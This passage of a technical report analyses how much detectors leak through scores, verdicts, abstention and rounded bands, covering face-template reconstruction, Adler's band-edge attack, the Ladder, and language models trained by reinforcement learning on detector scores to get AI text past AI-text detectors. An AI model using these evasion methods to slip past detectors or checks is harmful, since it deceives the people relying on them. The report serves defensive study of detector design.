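Similar searches also work against detectors with curved boundaries. Nelson and colleagues studied detectors for which either the allowed or the blocked inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. One example is an anomaly detector that allows everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. As the number of features grows, the queries needed to reconstruct such a boundary in full can grow exponentially, but those needed to find an input that passes with close to the smallest total change grow only polynomially, because the prober can leave most of the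 boundary unexplored.

In both papers, the prober can set the features directly. Someone who has to write an actual email or generate web traffic may not be able to produce the exact halfway point the search requires.

### Recovering a face template

The clearest comparison between scores and verdicts comes from face matching. The matcher reduces a photograph to a template of 512 numbers and accepts the photograph if this template is close enough to the one the user enrolled with. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) tried to recover the enrolled template from scores and from verdicts. The matcher kept the enrolled template encrypted throughout, but its answers still depended on that template.

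Suppose first that the matcher returns the squared distance between the enrolled template f and a submitted template q. That distance is

|f|² − 2f·q + |q|²

The prober knows q, and the unknown |f|² is the same in every answer, so subtracting one answer from all the others removes |f|² and leaves linear equations in f. Since f consists of 512 unknown numbers, 513 queries are enough.

The matcher accepts any template in a ball centred on f, with a radius equal to the threshold. A prober who sees only verdicts has to find the centre of that ball.

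1. The prober submits templates made from other people's faces until the matcher accepts one. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of such attempts that succeed, so this takes 1/FMR queries on average.
2. From the accepted template, the prober picks a random direction and a point far enough away to lie outside the ball, then bisects between the two. After P queries this gives a point very close to the ball's surface.
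3. The prober repeats this in d + 1 directions, where d is the length of the template.
4. All these points lie at the same distance from f, so the subtraction used for scores works again and gives the centre.

The attack takes an expected 1/FMR + P(d + 1) queries, where FMR is the false match rate and P is the number of bisection steps used to find each distance. Rahimi and colleagues used P = 20, so with d = 512 and a false match rate of 1%, the total is 100 + 20 × 513, or 10,360 queries. That is about twenty times as many as with scores, nearly all because each distance takes twenty steps to find, whereas a score gives it at once. With ten steps, the attack would need 5,230 queries, but Rahimi and colleagues did not test how much accuracy this would lose.

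Making the matcher stricter barely helps. At a false match rate of 0.1%, finding the first accepted face takes 1,000 attempts instead of 100, but the total number of attempts rises only to 11,260.

With the extra queries, the templates recovered from verdicts differed from the originals by less than 0.0001, while the matchers accepted distances of about 1.0 to 1.4. Rahimi and colleagues then generated face images from these templates, and at least 99% of the images passed the original matcher. In the hardest test, which used a different photograph of the person and a different face-recognition model, between 34% and 80% passed. Images made from score-based templates passed at about the same rate, 35% to 80%.

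All of this assumes that the prober can submit any list of 512 numbers directly to the matcher as a template. A compromised sensor would allow that, but an ordinary login screen would not, because it accepts only a camera image and computes the template itself. The prober also needs more than 10,000 attempts against the same person's account.

### When the first match is hard to find

The face attack is feasible because one stranger in a hundred, or in a thousand, already passes. *Exploit the Leak*, by Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, analyses a case where an attacker can't rely on such false matches. The templates are strings of bits, and the matcher accepts a string if it differs from the enrolled one in at most a set number of places.

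Suppose a template has 128 bits and the matcher tolerates up to 20 differing bits. If the matcher returns the number of differences, the prober can flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that lowers the count, which takes at most about 256 queries by the paper's formula. If it returns only a verdict, the prober must find a string within 20 bits of the target before the verdict changes. An exhaustive search could take 2^108 queries, or about 3 × 10^32. Once the prober has such a string, recovering the full template takes at most another 168 queries. Better-chosen guesses shorten the search, but the number of queries still grows exponentially with the length of the template.

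Returning only a verdict gives enormous protection here, but the calculation assumes that the prober has no better method than trying strings. A prober with a collection of other people's fingerprints or irises would start with those, and the false match rate would again determine how many attempts the first match takes. For most other detectors, finding an input that passes takes almost no effort. A spammer can always write a dull email that passes, and a bot operator can open the page in a normal browser.

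### Counting the possible answers

Yao gives a general limit on what a prober can learn from a small set of answers. Suppose the detector depends on a secret chosen uniformly at random and returns one of M possible answers to each query. After q queries, the prober has seen one of at most M^q sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final attempt. If the best blind guess works for a share ρ of the possible secrets, those attempts together work for a share of at most M^q·ρ, so the prober's chance of success is also at most M^q·ρ.

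With ρ at one in a billion, the limit loosens at very different speeds.

| Interface | Possible answers (M) | Highest possible success after 4 queries | Queries until the limit is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 16 in a billion | 30 |
| Four bands | 4 | 256 in a billion | 15 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | about 10% | 5 |

Once the limit reaches 100%, it rules nothing out, but the prober may still be unlikely to succeed. For example, a blind guess at a nine-digit secret code also has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. If a system answers only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess eliminates one code, and the chance of success after 30 guesses is still only 30 in a billion. If it answers "higher" or "lower", the prober can find the code within 30 queries by halving the remaining range each time. The theorem gives the same limit for both systems because each has two possible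 answers.

A small answer set is also not enough to establish protection, because the limit depends just as much on ρ. If one bland comment passes whatever the filter's secret settings are, then ρ is 1 and the limit guarantees no protection even before the first query. A spammer has a harder task because the message must keep its sales pitch, but the best blind rewrite of a typical advert will still pass far more often than one time in a billion. If the detector has no secret because its model is public, the prober can study it offline without sending any queries.

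### Six interfaces compared

Yao also compared interfaces experimentally on three detectors, using real photographs and images from four generators. Two detectors were heads trained on public CLIP features, one linear and one a small neural network. The third was a ready-made detector, also built on CLIP. For each interface, the simulated prober trained a surrogate on up to 4,500 answers and used it to edit new images, again changing each pixel value by at most 8. The entries are attack success rates.

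| Interface | Linear head | Neural-network head | Ready-made detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single score | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Single score, rounded to 8 bits | 92% | 97% | not tested |
| Top label only | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Verdict | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Verdict with abstention | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Every attempt succeeded against both detectors that Yao tested with plain verdicts. A verdict can't contain more information than the score behind it, although verdicts appear to protect less than single scores here. The rows also differ in how the surrogate was trained and in what counted as success, since crossing one threshold is easier than making a label rank first out of five. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence of how much each interface leaks.

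With only 256 verdicts, 128 for training the surrogate and 128 for checking it, the prober reached 100% success against the linear head. Score-guided random search had stalled at 41% on a simple detector of this kind, so a better method can more than make up for seeing only verdicts instead of scores.

These surrogates, trained only on verdicts, predicted the detector's scores poorly. For the two trained heads, 95% of their errors on held-out images were below about 0.70, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, compared with about 0.005 for surrogates trained on full sets of scores. The attacks still worked, presumably because a surrogate can still learn from verdicts which way the boundary lies, and the prober needs little more than that. An operator who measures how closely a surrogate reproduces the scores could therefore wrongly conclude that the detector is safe.

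The small number of verdicts needed depends on the CLIP features being public. The face-matching attack used thousands because it recovered 512 private numbers almost exactly.

### What abstention changes

Of the interfaces compared, only abstention made a large difference on all three detectors. It withholds the score and also shrinks the set of inputs that pass, because an edited image that only just crosses the old boundary now gets no decision.

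Suppose the toy detector blocks at 0.70 or above, allows below 0.30 and abstains in between. The comment (2, 1, 0) has log-odds of 1.5. To get through the original filter, its author had to lower that by 0.65, to below 0.847. With abstention, the log-odds must fall below −0.847, a drop of 2.35. Removing both links lowers the score only to 0.378, which is still in the undecided range, so the author must also remove the repetition for the comment to pass.

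The prober can still bisect to find the boundary between "undecided" and "allow". With three possible answers, the counting limit at one in a billion guarantees nothing after 19 queries, instead of 30 with two. Abstention can lower the prober's chances because ρ falls when fewer inputs pass. But if the operator treats every undecided input as blocked, the result is a plain verdict with a stricter threshold. Yao's comparison doesn't include a plain verdict at an equally strict threshold, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from strictness and how much from the prober getting less useful answers.

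The stricter filter also burdens honest users. On the toy detector, a newcomer who posts one link and doesn't repeat anyone else scores 0.500. The original filter allowed that comment, but the new one leaves it undecided, so the site has to review it, ask the newcomer for further proof, or turn them away. A face matcher can easily ask for another photograph, but a payment system that leaves a purchase undecided may lose the sale. The burden is also likely to fall repeatedly on the same people, whose ordinary behaviour is slightly unusual by the model's measure.

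An attack success rate doesn't count the honest inputs that a detector declines. A detector that abstained on every image would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the share of honest inputs declined. That share could matter in Yao's results. On the two trained heads, the edited images' average score for the target class was only about 0.01 below that of genuine images in the class. Averages can hide large differences between individual images, but a rule that rejects all of the edited images on so small a margin may well reject many genuine ones.

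The zero success rates also don't prove that the detectors are robust, because they come from one attack method and a stronger one could succeed. Against the ready-made detector, success rose from 3% to 9% when the prober collected 4,500 answers instead of 256. Yao therefore treats the measured margin between genuine and edited images as an upper bound on the true margin, which could be negative.

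Yao also proves a limit that holds for every interface. The largest margin that any detector can guarantee from pixels alone equals the *total variation distance* between genuine images and the closest imitation that permitted edits can produce. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the two sources' probabilities of producing an image in the set. If edits can reduce it to zero, a detector that abstains on the fakes must abstain on genuine images just as often.

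## Can someone learn to pass the threshold every time?

Someone who can train a text generator on a detector's scores can get most of the generator's output past that detector. Training takes thousands of queries, but the generator can then write new texts that pass without further queries.

### Searching and learning

A prober who uses hill climbing or a surrogate still has to work on every new input. Learning instead changes whatever produces the inputs, such as a person's writing habits or a language model's weights, so that new inputs tend to pass from the start.

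Suppose a search takes 100 queries per text and training takes 10,000 in total. For 100 texts, both take 10,000 queries. For 10,000 texts, the search takes a million queries, while training still takes 10,000.

A limit of five queries per text would stop this search but not the training, because a client can submit 10,000 different texts once each.

### Scores as rewards

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by rating its attempts and making the better ones more likely. The rating is called a *reward*, and a risk score can serve as one if it is inverted so that lower risk gives a higher reward.

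In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two continuations of each prompt and sent both to a detector. They trained the model to prefer the one with the lower risk score, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. As in hill climbing, only the order of the scores mattered. Using the scores directly as rewards in more general training methods gave much worse results.

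Several later studies compare a larger group of attempts. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 minus its risk score, and training makes attempts more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose three drafts score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 on a detector that blocks at 0.70. Their rewards are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, so training favours the third draft even though the detector blocks all three. If the detector returns only verdicts, all three drafts get a reward of 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

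This would happen often at the start of training, when most attempts fail. If 3% of a model's texts pass, both texts in a pair get the same verdict 94% of the time, and no text passes in 78% of groups of eight. The waste shrinks as the model improves, and half of the pairs are useful once half of its texts pass. Withholding the score therefore slows the early stages most, and a prober could get through those stages by training against a different detector first.

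Nicks and colleagues also expect training on verdicts to be less efficient, because they would have to discard every tied pair, but they did not test this. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, likewise preferred detectors with continuous scores because these let a model improve in small steps.

### Training against AI-text detectors

Nicks and colleagues tried their method on a creative-writing task modelled on a classroom exercise. They set the threshold of Originality, a commercial detector, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories. The detector then caught 89% of the stories by a small chat model. After the model was trained for two hours, the detector caught 32% of its stories, and after a second round of training, 23%. In a separate test on an open-source detector, fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for a clear effect. That many queries to a commercial detector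 would usually cost less than $150.

The training also carried over to other kinds of writing. Nicks and colleagues trained a chat model on scored answers to general instructions, then asked it for essays. They measured the detector's *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC on the essays fell from 0.83 to 0.43. Training on essays lowered it further, to 0.26.

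David and Gervais trained six paraphrasing models, each against one commercial detector, using the output of the detector's interface as the reward. Between 78.6% and 96.2% of the rewritten texts passed, depending on the detector.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) give the clearest demonstration that a model can learn to evade detectors and then do so without querying them. They trained a paraphrasing model on the scores of two detectors, and their settings imply that this took roughly 240,000 scored drafts. The model then rewrote 14,656 AI-written texts once each, with no access to any detector. At thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts, four detectors caught an average of 45% of the originals and 2.4% of the rewrites. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the average only to 28%.

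Two of the four detectors were not used in training. Binoculars' catch rate fell from 37% to 0.2%, and MAGE's fell from 84% to 9%. MAGE still ranked a random rewrite as more suspicious than a random human text 89% of the time, but a threshold high enough to avoid flagging 99% of human texts missed most rewrites.

All of these experiments trained language models. A person who sees scores for enough drafts may also learn what raises them, but the experiments don't show how quickly.

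### Why the training transfers

Detectors built for the same job often rely on similar clues, so a model that learns to avoid those clues may also evade detectors it wasn't trained against. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against an open-source detector from OpenAI, the AUROC of Originality, a detector that uses a similar language model, fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Training against a simple detector based on word probabilities lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, but OpenAI's barely changed, going from 0.84 to 0.86.

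Nicks and colleagues suggest that the detectors hardest to train against rely on clues that other accurate detectors also use, so learning to beat them helps more against other detectors. *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) likewise found that a model trained against a weak detector did poorly against a strong one.

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a paraphrasing model on MAGE's scores while requiring its rewrites to stay close to the original meaning, then tested the rewrites on five detectors. The table gives the share of AI texts that passed.

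| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | Trained on MAGE's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| OpenAI's detector | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

The effect was by far the largest on MAGE. Much of the apparent transfer to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT came from the paraphrasing itself, which requires no detector feedback.

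Transfer can also fail or make texts easier to detect. When Wang and colleagues tested the AuthorMist model on MAGE, only 6% of its rewrites passed. With RADAR, 28% of the original texts passed, but only 1% did after Ranganath and Ramesh's model rewrote them.

### Commercial detectors in 2026

Commercial detectors can be very accurate on undisguised text. In a check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human-written texts and every text in a sample from recent language models.

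Detectors do much worse once someone disguises the text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers or write new ones. For papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram missed 13.5% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38.4%. The researchers then ran the texts through a commercial *humanizer*, a service that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors, and both detectors missed more than 96%.

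The humanizer's method is secret, so this result doesn't show that its makers trained it on detector scores. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Newer detectors may catch more humanized text. *Triospect* (2026) reports a marked improvement over a baseline detector that often failed against commercial humanizers.

### A low score and a harmless input

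The toy detector counts links because spam often contains them. A spammer can lower the score by spelling out a web address in words, but the comment is still spam. A newcomer can also lower the score by no longer repeating earlier comments, which does improve the comment. The operator can't distinguish these two changes using only the score.

An AI-text detector is meant to identify a text's origin, and machine rewriting doesn't change it. Every machine-written text that passes as human is therefore a detector error, however well it reads.

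A model trained only to get a low score will exploit such mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes more generally how a system's measured score can rise while its real performance stays flat or gets worse. *How well can machine-generated texts be identified* (2023), an early experiment with machine-written tweets, needed a separate penalty for text made up of special characters, even when the detector classified it as human. When Nicks and colleagues used too weak a penalty for straying, a passage about brain imaging turned into nonsense about lost army battalions. GPTZero still rated that model's output as more human than real human writing.

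*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes two entries in a contest to get AI text past hidden detectors. The team trained a small model against a stand-in detector, and the share of its texts that passed the stand-in rose from 1.5% to 98.5%. The 98.5% figure allowed up to ten tries per text, with the stand-in checking each one, so it reflects search as well as learning. With a single try, 59% passed. Training also damaged the writing in subtle ways. The model's texts averaged 374 words instead of 551, used a less varied vocabulary and repeated more phrases. Against the hidden detectors, the two entries came only sixth and seventh.

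This damage matters to a prober who needs the text to be useful. Ranganath and Ramesh measured it by automatically testing whether the original and the rewrite implied each other. Ordinary paraphrases scored 0.97 out of 1, while the trained model's rewrites scored 0.32.

Wang and colleagues show that a prober can avoid much of this loss. When they trained with their constraint on meaning, 73% of texts passed MAGE, compared with 90% when they trained for evasion alone. The constrained rewrites did as well as ordinary paraphrases on their measure of similarity to the original. They caution that this measure doesn't fully establish that two texts mean the same thing.

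### Does retraining the detector restore the balance?

An operator can collect texts that got past the detector and retrain it on them. RADAR's developers did something similar in advance by training it against a paraphrasing model. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate human-written news articles, without using any detector's scores. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, RADAR's catch rate fell from 93% to 62% or 32%, depending on how they chose the training examples. The catch rate of another detector, LLM-DetectAIve, fell from 31% to below 2% in both cases. They suggest that RADAR's training may be why it held up better than two other detectors, though they did not check this explanation. Hiding the score can't prevent someone from training a language model this way, since it requires no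 queries to the detector.

Retraining a detector can help against rewriting tools it wasn't trained on. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained on one paraphraser's output kept an AUROC above 0.94 against a different one. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) alternates between training a detector and training an attacker, so that the detector keeps training on new evasion attempts.

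Wang and colleagues gave RADAR, a strengthened detector, a harder test by letting the prober train on RADAR's own scores. On texts from another collection, RADAR let through 44% of the unaltered AI texts, 72% after ordinary paraphrasing and 95% after rewriting by a model trained on its scores. Its earlier resistance to a model trained on MAGE's scores had depended on the prober not having RADAR's.

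Nicks and colleagues argue that a prober can train against each new detector, though they did not retrain a detector to test this. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) offer some support in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*. Their attacker had access to the detector's output and the human texts in its training data. The attacker's model could disrupt a detector's training even when the training data correctly labelled everything the model had generated.

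Retraining therefore helps most when the prober can't get scores from the new version. If the interface still returns scores, the prober can run another round of training against it. For each retraining, the operator needs new examples of disguised text and must check that the new version hasn't started to flag honest people.

Most robustness tests alter only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human writing, so a detector can score well by recognising the alteration. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same alterations to both the AI and human texts. Across nine detectors, the apparent gains in AUROC disappeared, and in the worst cases detectors misclassified all of the altered human texts. A retrained detector could therefore penalise people who used a tool to polish their own writing.

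A detector can also judge several texts from the same source together. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained language models against Fast-DetectGPT and lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUROC of a detector based on writing style barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96, and training the models directly against that detector was no more effective. However, the style detector had the advantage of 100 samples from each original model.

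They then built a paraphraser that imitates particular human authors, and it got past every detector they tested when the detector saw only one document. Pooling documents made detection possible again. On Reddit comments, five were enough to detect a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, but the paraphraser remained hard to detect with up to 50.

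## Does rounding the score into bands stop the leak?

Rounding slows down a prober who can make only small changes to an input, because most small changes don't change the reported score. A prober who knows about the rounding can get around it by testing inputs that score near the edge of a band, though this takes more queries and sometimes gives a worse result.

### The case for rounding

Suppose the toy detector rounds every score to the nearest 0.1 before returning it, so that 0.8 covers scores from 0.75 to 0.85. If a commenter lowers the repetition x2 of the comment scoring 0.818 from 1 to 0.9, the true score falls to 0.810, but the detector still returns 0.8. A hill climber therefore cannot tell this useful change from a useless one.

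Gradient estimation with small steps fails too. Raising x1 from 2.0 to 2.1 doesn't change the reported score, so the estimated slope is 0. Raising it from 2.2 to 2.3 crosses a band edge, so the reported score jumps by 0.1 and the estimated slope is 1, about eight times the true value.

Rounding doesn't hide large changes in the score. The hill climb that got the toy comment through in four queries used scores of 0.818, 0.731, 0.881 and 0.500. Rounded to 0.1, these become 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. Every comparison between them gives the same result, so the comment still passes after four queries. Rounding therefore helps more against someone making faint edits to a photograph than against someone who can delete a link.

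The biometrics industry adopted score rounding early. The Open Group's *CDSA/CSSM Authentication* (2000), an industry standard for software that checks biometrics such as fingerprints and faces, warns that a rogue application could use the returned scores to refine a synthetic image until it passes. It states that returning "only discrete increments of score" "eliminates this method of attack". The BioAPI Consortium made the same claim in version 1.1 of its specification in 2001, which became a US national standard a year later as ANSI INCITS's *BioAPI Specification* (2002). The Open Group added that the rounding needed depends on the type of biometric and the algorithm, but its discussion of the attack gave no step size.

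### A test on a face matcher

*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) tested the claim on a commercial face matcher. Unlike with a risk score, the prober wants to raise a match score, because a higher number means a closer resemblance to the enrolled person. The simulated prober knew only the target's identity and could submit any image for comparison.

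Plain hill climbing on this matcher starts with whichever of several strangers' photographs scores highest. It then adds or subtracts *eigenfaces*, ghostly face-like patterns that capture the main ways in which a collection of faces differs, and keeps whatever raises the score. Rounding defeats this because a small amount of one eigenface rarely moves the score into another band. Adler changed each round as follows:

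1. Pick one quarter of the image to improve, and add random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter. Use bisection to find the smallest amount of noise that lowers the reported score by one band.
2. With the noise in place, try 15 different amounts of an eigenface in the chosen quarter, and keep the amount with the highest reported score.
3. Remove the noise and keep the improvement.

The noise keeps the image just below a band edge, so even a slight improvement lifts it back into the higher band. Adler ran this for 3,000 rounds on each of five randomly chosen target images, at three step sizes. Each run took 135,000 comparisons, an average of 45 per round, and lasted about two hours on a desktop computer of the time.

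Raw match scores mean little outside one product, so Adler converted them to *confidence*, the probability that two images with a given score show the same person. The table gives the results for a representative image, which started at a confidence of 0.229.

| Step between reported scores | Final confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (in effect, no rounding) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

Coarser steps slowed the climb and lowered the final score, but every run still finished above 0.95, even with the coarsest steps. Initial tests on three other matchers gave similar results.

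Adler conceded that an image built at the coarsest setting, where one step could change the confidence by up to 10.6%, would not get past a matcher whose threshold lets in 1% of impostors. Rounding had therefore kept this prober from logging in, although it had not hidden what the target looked like. Adler argued that such a coarse step also removes much of the score's value to honest applications, and that a better attack was likely. The prober had used only 100 eigenfaces and stopped after 3,000 rounds, and its division into quarters was arbitrary. However, Adler only predicted the better attack, and five targets are too few to say how often the coarsest setting would keep a prober out.

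Score-following methods that don't account for rounding still need fine-grained scores. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) also builds faces from eigenfaces, and its stated limitations include needing fine-grained similarity scores and about 40,000 queries per image.

### Working at a band edge

Adler explains in slides on the same experiment that the method works because face matchers add up evidence from different parts of the face. Noise in one quarter lowers the total but doesn't change how much an improvement in another quarter raises it.

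The toy detector also adds up its features, so the same method works on it. The prober wants the score to fall, so they need an input that scores just above the edge of a band. Starting from (2, 1, 0), the prober raises x1 from 2 to 2.24, which brings the true score to 0.851 and the returned score to 0.9. Lowering x2 by 0.1 then brings the true score to 0.844, and the detector returns 0.8. The same reduction did not change the returned score when the comment's true score was 0.818. The prober keeps the reduction in x2, puts x1 back to 2 and tests the next change.

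This works only if the prober can make some part of the input worse in small steps without affecting the rest. A photograph has many such parts, but a payment with only a few fields may not, especially if the detector evaluates the fields in combination.

Each band edge also works like a threshold that a prober can find by bisection. A prober can't work out the overall scale of the weights from verdicts alone, but can from two edges at known scores. If x2 and x3 are zero, the reported score changes from 0.7 to 0.8 at x1 = 2.099 and from 0.8 to 0.9 at x1 = 2.735, a distance of 0.636. The unrounded scores at those edges are 0.75 and 0.85, and their log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099 and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735, also differ by 0.636. The weight of x1 is therefore 0.636/0.636, or 1.0. Finding both edges to within 0.001 takes about twenty queries.

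### Solving for the weights with rounded scores

A prober might instead ignore the rounding and repeat the four queries that recovered the toy detector's weights from three-decimal scores.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | True score | Returned score | Log-odds | Minus the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.847 | (this is the constant) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.85 |
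| (0, 1, 0) | 0.378 | 0.4 | −0.405 | 0.44 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.142 | 0.1 | −2.197 | −1.35 |

The true weights are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8. The copied weights all have the right sign, so the prober knows which way to push each feature, but their sizes are inaccurate. The copy ranks account age as the most influential feature, when links matter more.

These errors can make the prober's edits fail. The copy predicts that raising x3 to 0.33 will get the comment (2, 1, 0) through, but the detector scores the result at 0.775 and blocks it, because x3 has to reach 0.82. A prober who allows for error and raises x3 to 1 gets the comment through on the first try.

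The error is largest for x3 because the bands have unequal widths in log-odds. The 0.5 band spans 0.40, while the 0.1 band spans 1.21. A returned score of 0.0 or 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so it can't be used in this calculation. A prober can therefore estimate weights more accurately with inputs that score near 0.5. Adding x3 = 1 to the comment (1, 0, 0) takes the returned score from 0.5 to 0.3 and gives a weight of −0.85, which is much closer to the true weight, though partly by luck. More queries from varied starting points would average out some of the remaining error.

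In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested how rounding scores affected their attempts to copy models. At the time, BigML returned scores with five decimal places and Amazon with sixteen significant digits. For logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the copies. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone.

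Rounding protected some decision trees more than others. The attack on trees uses the confidence value to tell one leaf from another, so it fails when rounding gives two leaves the same value. For two of the classification trees, rounding did not weaken the attack until scores were cut to two decimals. For the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. Rounding confidence values had no effect on attacks against regression trees, which predict a number, because each leaf had its own output value.

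An experiment from 2015 gave a more hopeful result. Researchers reconstructed the faces of people in a recogniser's training data, using slopes estimated from its confidence scores. When they rounded the scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. They concluded that rounded scores could stay useful while resisting reconstruction. But rounding flattens the slopes this attack followed, and the researchers did not try an attack that works at the band edges, such as the one Adler published in 2004.

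### Recovering a position inside a band

Bisection requires precise control of the input, which a prober submitting photographs through a camera lacks because each picture comes out slightly different. The variation can still help the prober, because it pushes some pictures across a band edge. The share that cross depends on how close the input was to that edge, so the prober can use it to estimate the distance. Engineers use the same effect, called *dithering*, to measure signals more finely than their instruments can display.

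In the toy detector, the band 0.8 covers log-odds from 1.099 to 1.735. The comment (2, 1, 0) has log-odds of 1.5, which is 63% of the way up the band. Suppose the prober submits it many times, each time raising x1 by a random amount between 0 and 0.636, the full width of the band. The detector returns 0.9 whenever the random amount exceeds 0.235, which happens in 63% of queries. The share of queries that return 0.9 therefore equals the comment's position in the band.

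After n queries, this share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share. The error is largest when p is one half, so it is never more than 0.5/√n. A hundred queries locate the comment to within about 5% of the band's width, and 10,000 to within 0.5%. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many queries, whereas bisection needs only three or four more.

A hill climber can compare two versions of a comment by applying the same variation to both and seeing which returns the higher band more often, without knowing the exact position or the size of the variation. Lowering x2 from 1 to 0.9 reduces the share of queries that return the higher band from 63% to 55%. With 100 queries for each version, the hill climber would rank the two correctly about 87% of the time, and with 400 each, about 99%. With exact scores, one query for each would be enough. Rounding hasn't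 removed the information here, but this small comparison now takes several hundred times as many queries.

### Reporting only real improvements

Machine-learning competitions have a related problem. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, lets teams submit predictions repeatedly and scores them against hidden answers. A team can use these scores to fit the hidden answers without building a better model. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores to five decimal places.

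Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack. A team submits many random guesses at yes-or-no answers, keeps those that happen to score better than half, and takes a majority vote on each answer. Each rounded score reveals very little, but the vote combines hundreds of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's apparent advantage over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), for k submissions and n hidden answers, even if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n. In their simulation, n was 4,000, so the rounding step would be about 0.016. The final entry scored well on the public leaderboard but did no better than chance on answers that the leaderboard hadn't used.

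Their alternative, the Ladder, stores the best error rate it has reported to each team. If a new submission's error rate is lower than the stored rate by more than a set step η, the team sees the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the team sees the stored rate again.

Blum and Hardt prove that, after t submissions, the probability that the reported best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

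exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·log(4t/η) + 1)

The true best is the lowest error rate that any of the team's submissions would have on unlimited new data, and ε is any margin above zero. With a well-chosen step η, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, so many extra submissions raise this bound only slightly. The proof counts the possible sequences of answers a team could receive. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a team can see only about 1/η improvements, and every other answer repeats an earlier number.

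The Ladder reveals much less than ordinary rounding. A score rounded to 0.1 has 11 possible values, so 10,000 queries can reveal up to about 34,600 bits of information. Over the same number of queries, plain verdicts can reveal up to 10,000 bits, and the Ladder with a step of 0.1 can reveal at most about 223.

The Ladder would also hinder Adler's method, which returns to the same edge repeatedly. When an input does worse, the Ladder returns the previous best score, so the prober can't see when an input's score drops below an edge. Each improvement also moves the next edge further away.

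Blum and Hardt found that their method had little effect on honest competitors. They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, using a version of their method that sets its own step size by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The guarantee covers only the best result so far and gives no estimate for most submissions. That suits a competition, but a merchant needs a score for every payment, and each payment's score is unrelated to the lowest one the merchant has seen. The guarantee fits a login screen better, because there one person makes several attempts at the same thing.

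The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has one account. A second account starts a new ladder with all its edges intact. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that avoids this assumption by keeping one ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

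Most importantly, the theorem covers the accuracy of a leaderboard, not the difficulty of passing a threshold. If a prober lowers the score in large drops, the Ladder reports each one. On the toy detector with a Ladder step of 0.1, removing one link from (2, 1, 0) lowers the score from 0.818 to 0.622. The Ladder reports 0.6, and that one change is enough for the comment to pass. If the client also sees a verdict for each query, the prober can ignore the Ladder and bisect on the verdict.

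### Choosing the bands

The number of decimal places is a poor guide to protection. Yao's prober did as well with scores rounded to 256 levels as with unrounded ones. Protection depends on whether a prober's edits can change the score enough to move it into another band. A designer can measure this by applying typical edits to blocked inputs and counting how often the band changes. If most edits change it, the rounding gives little protection.

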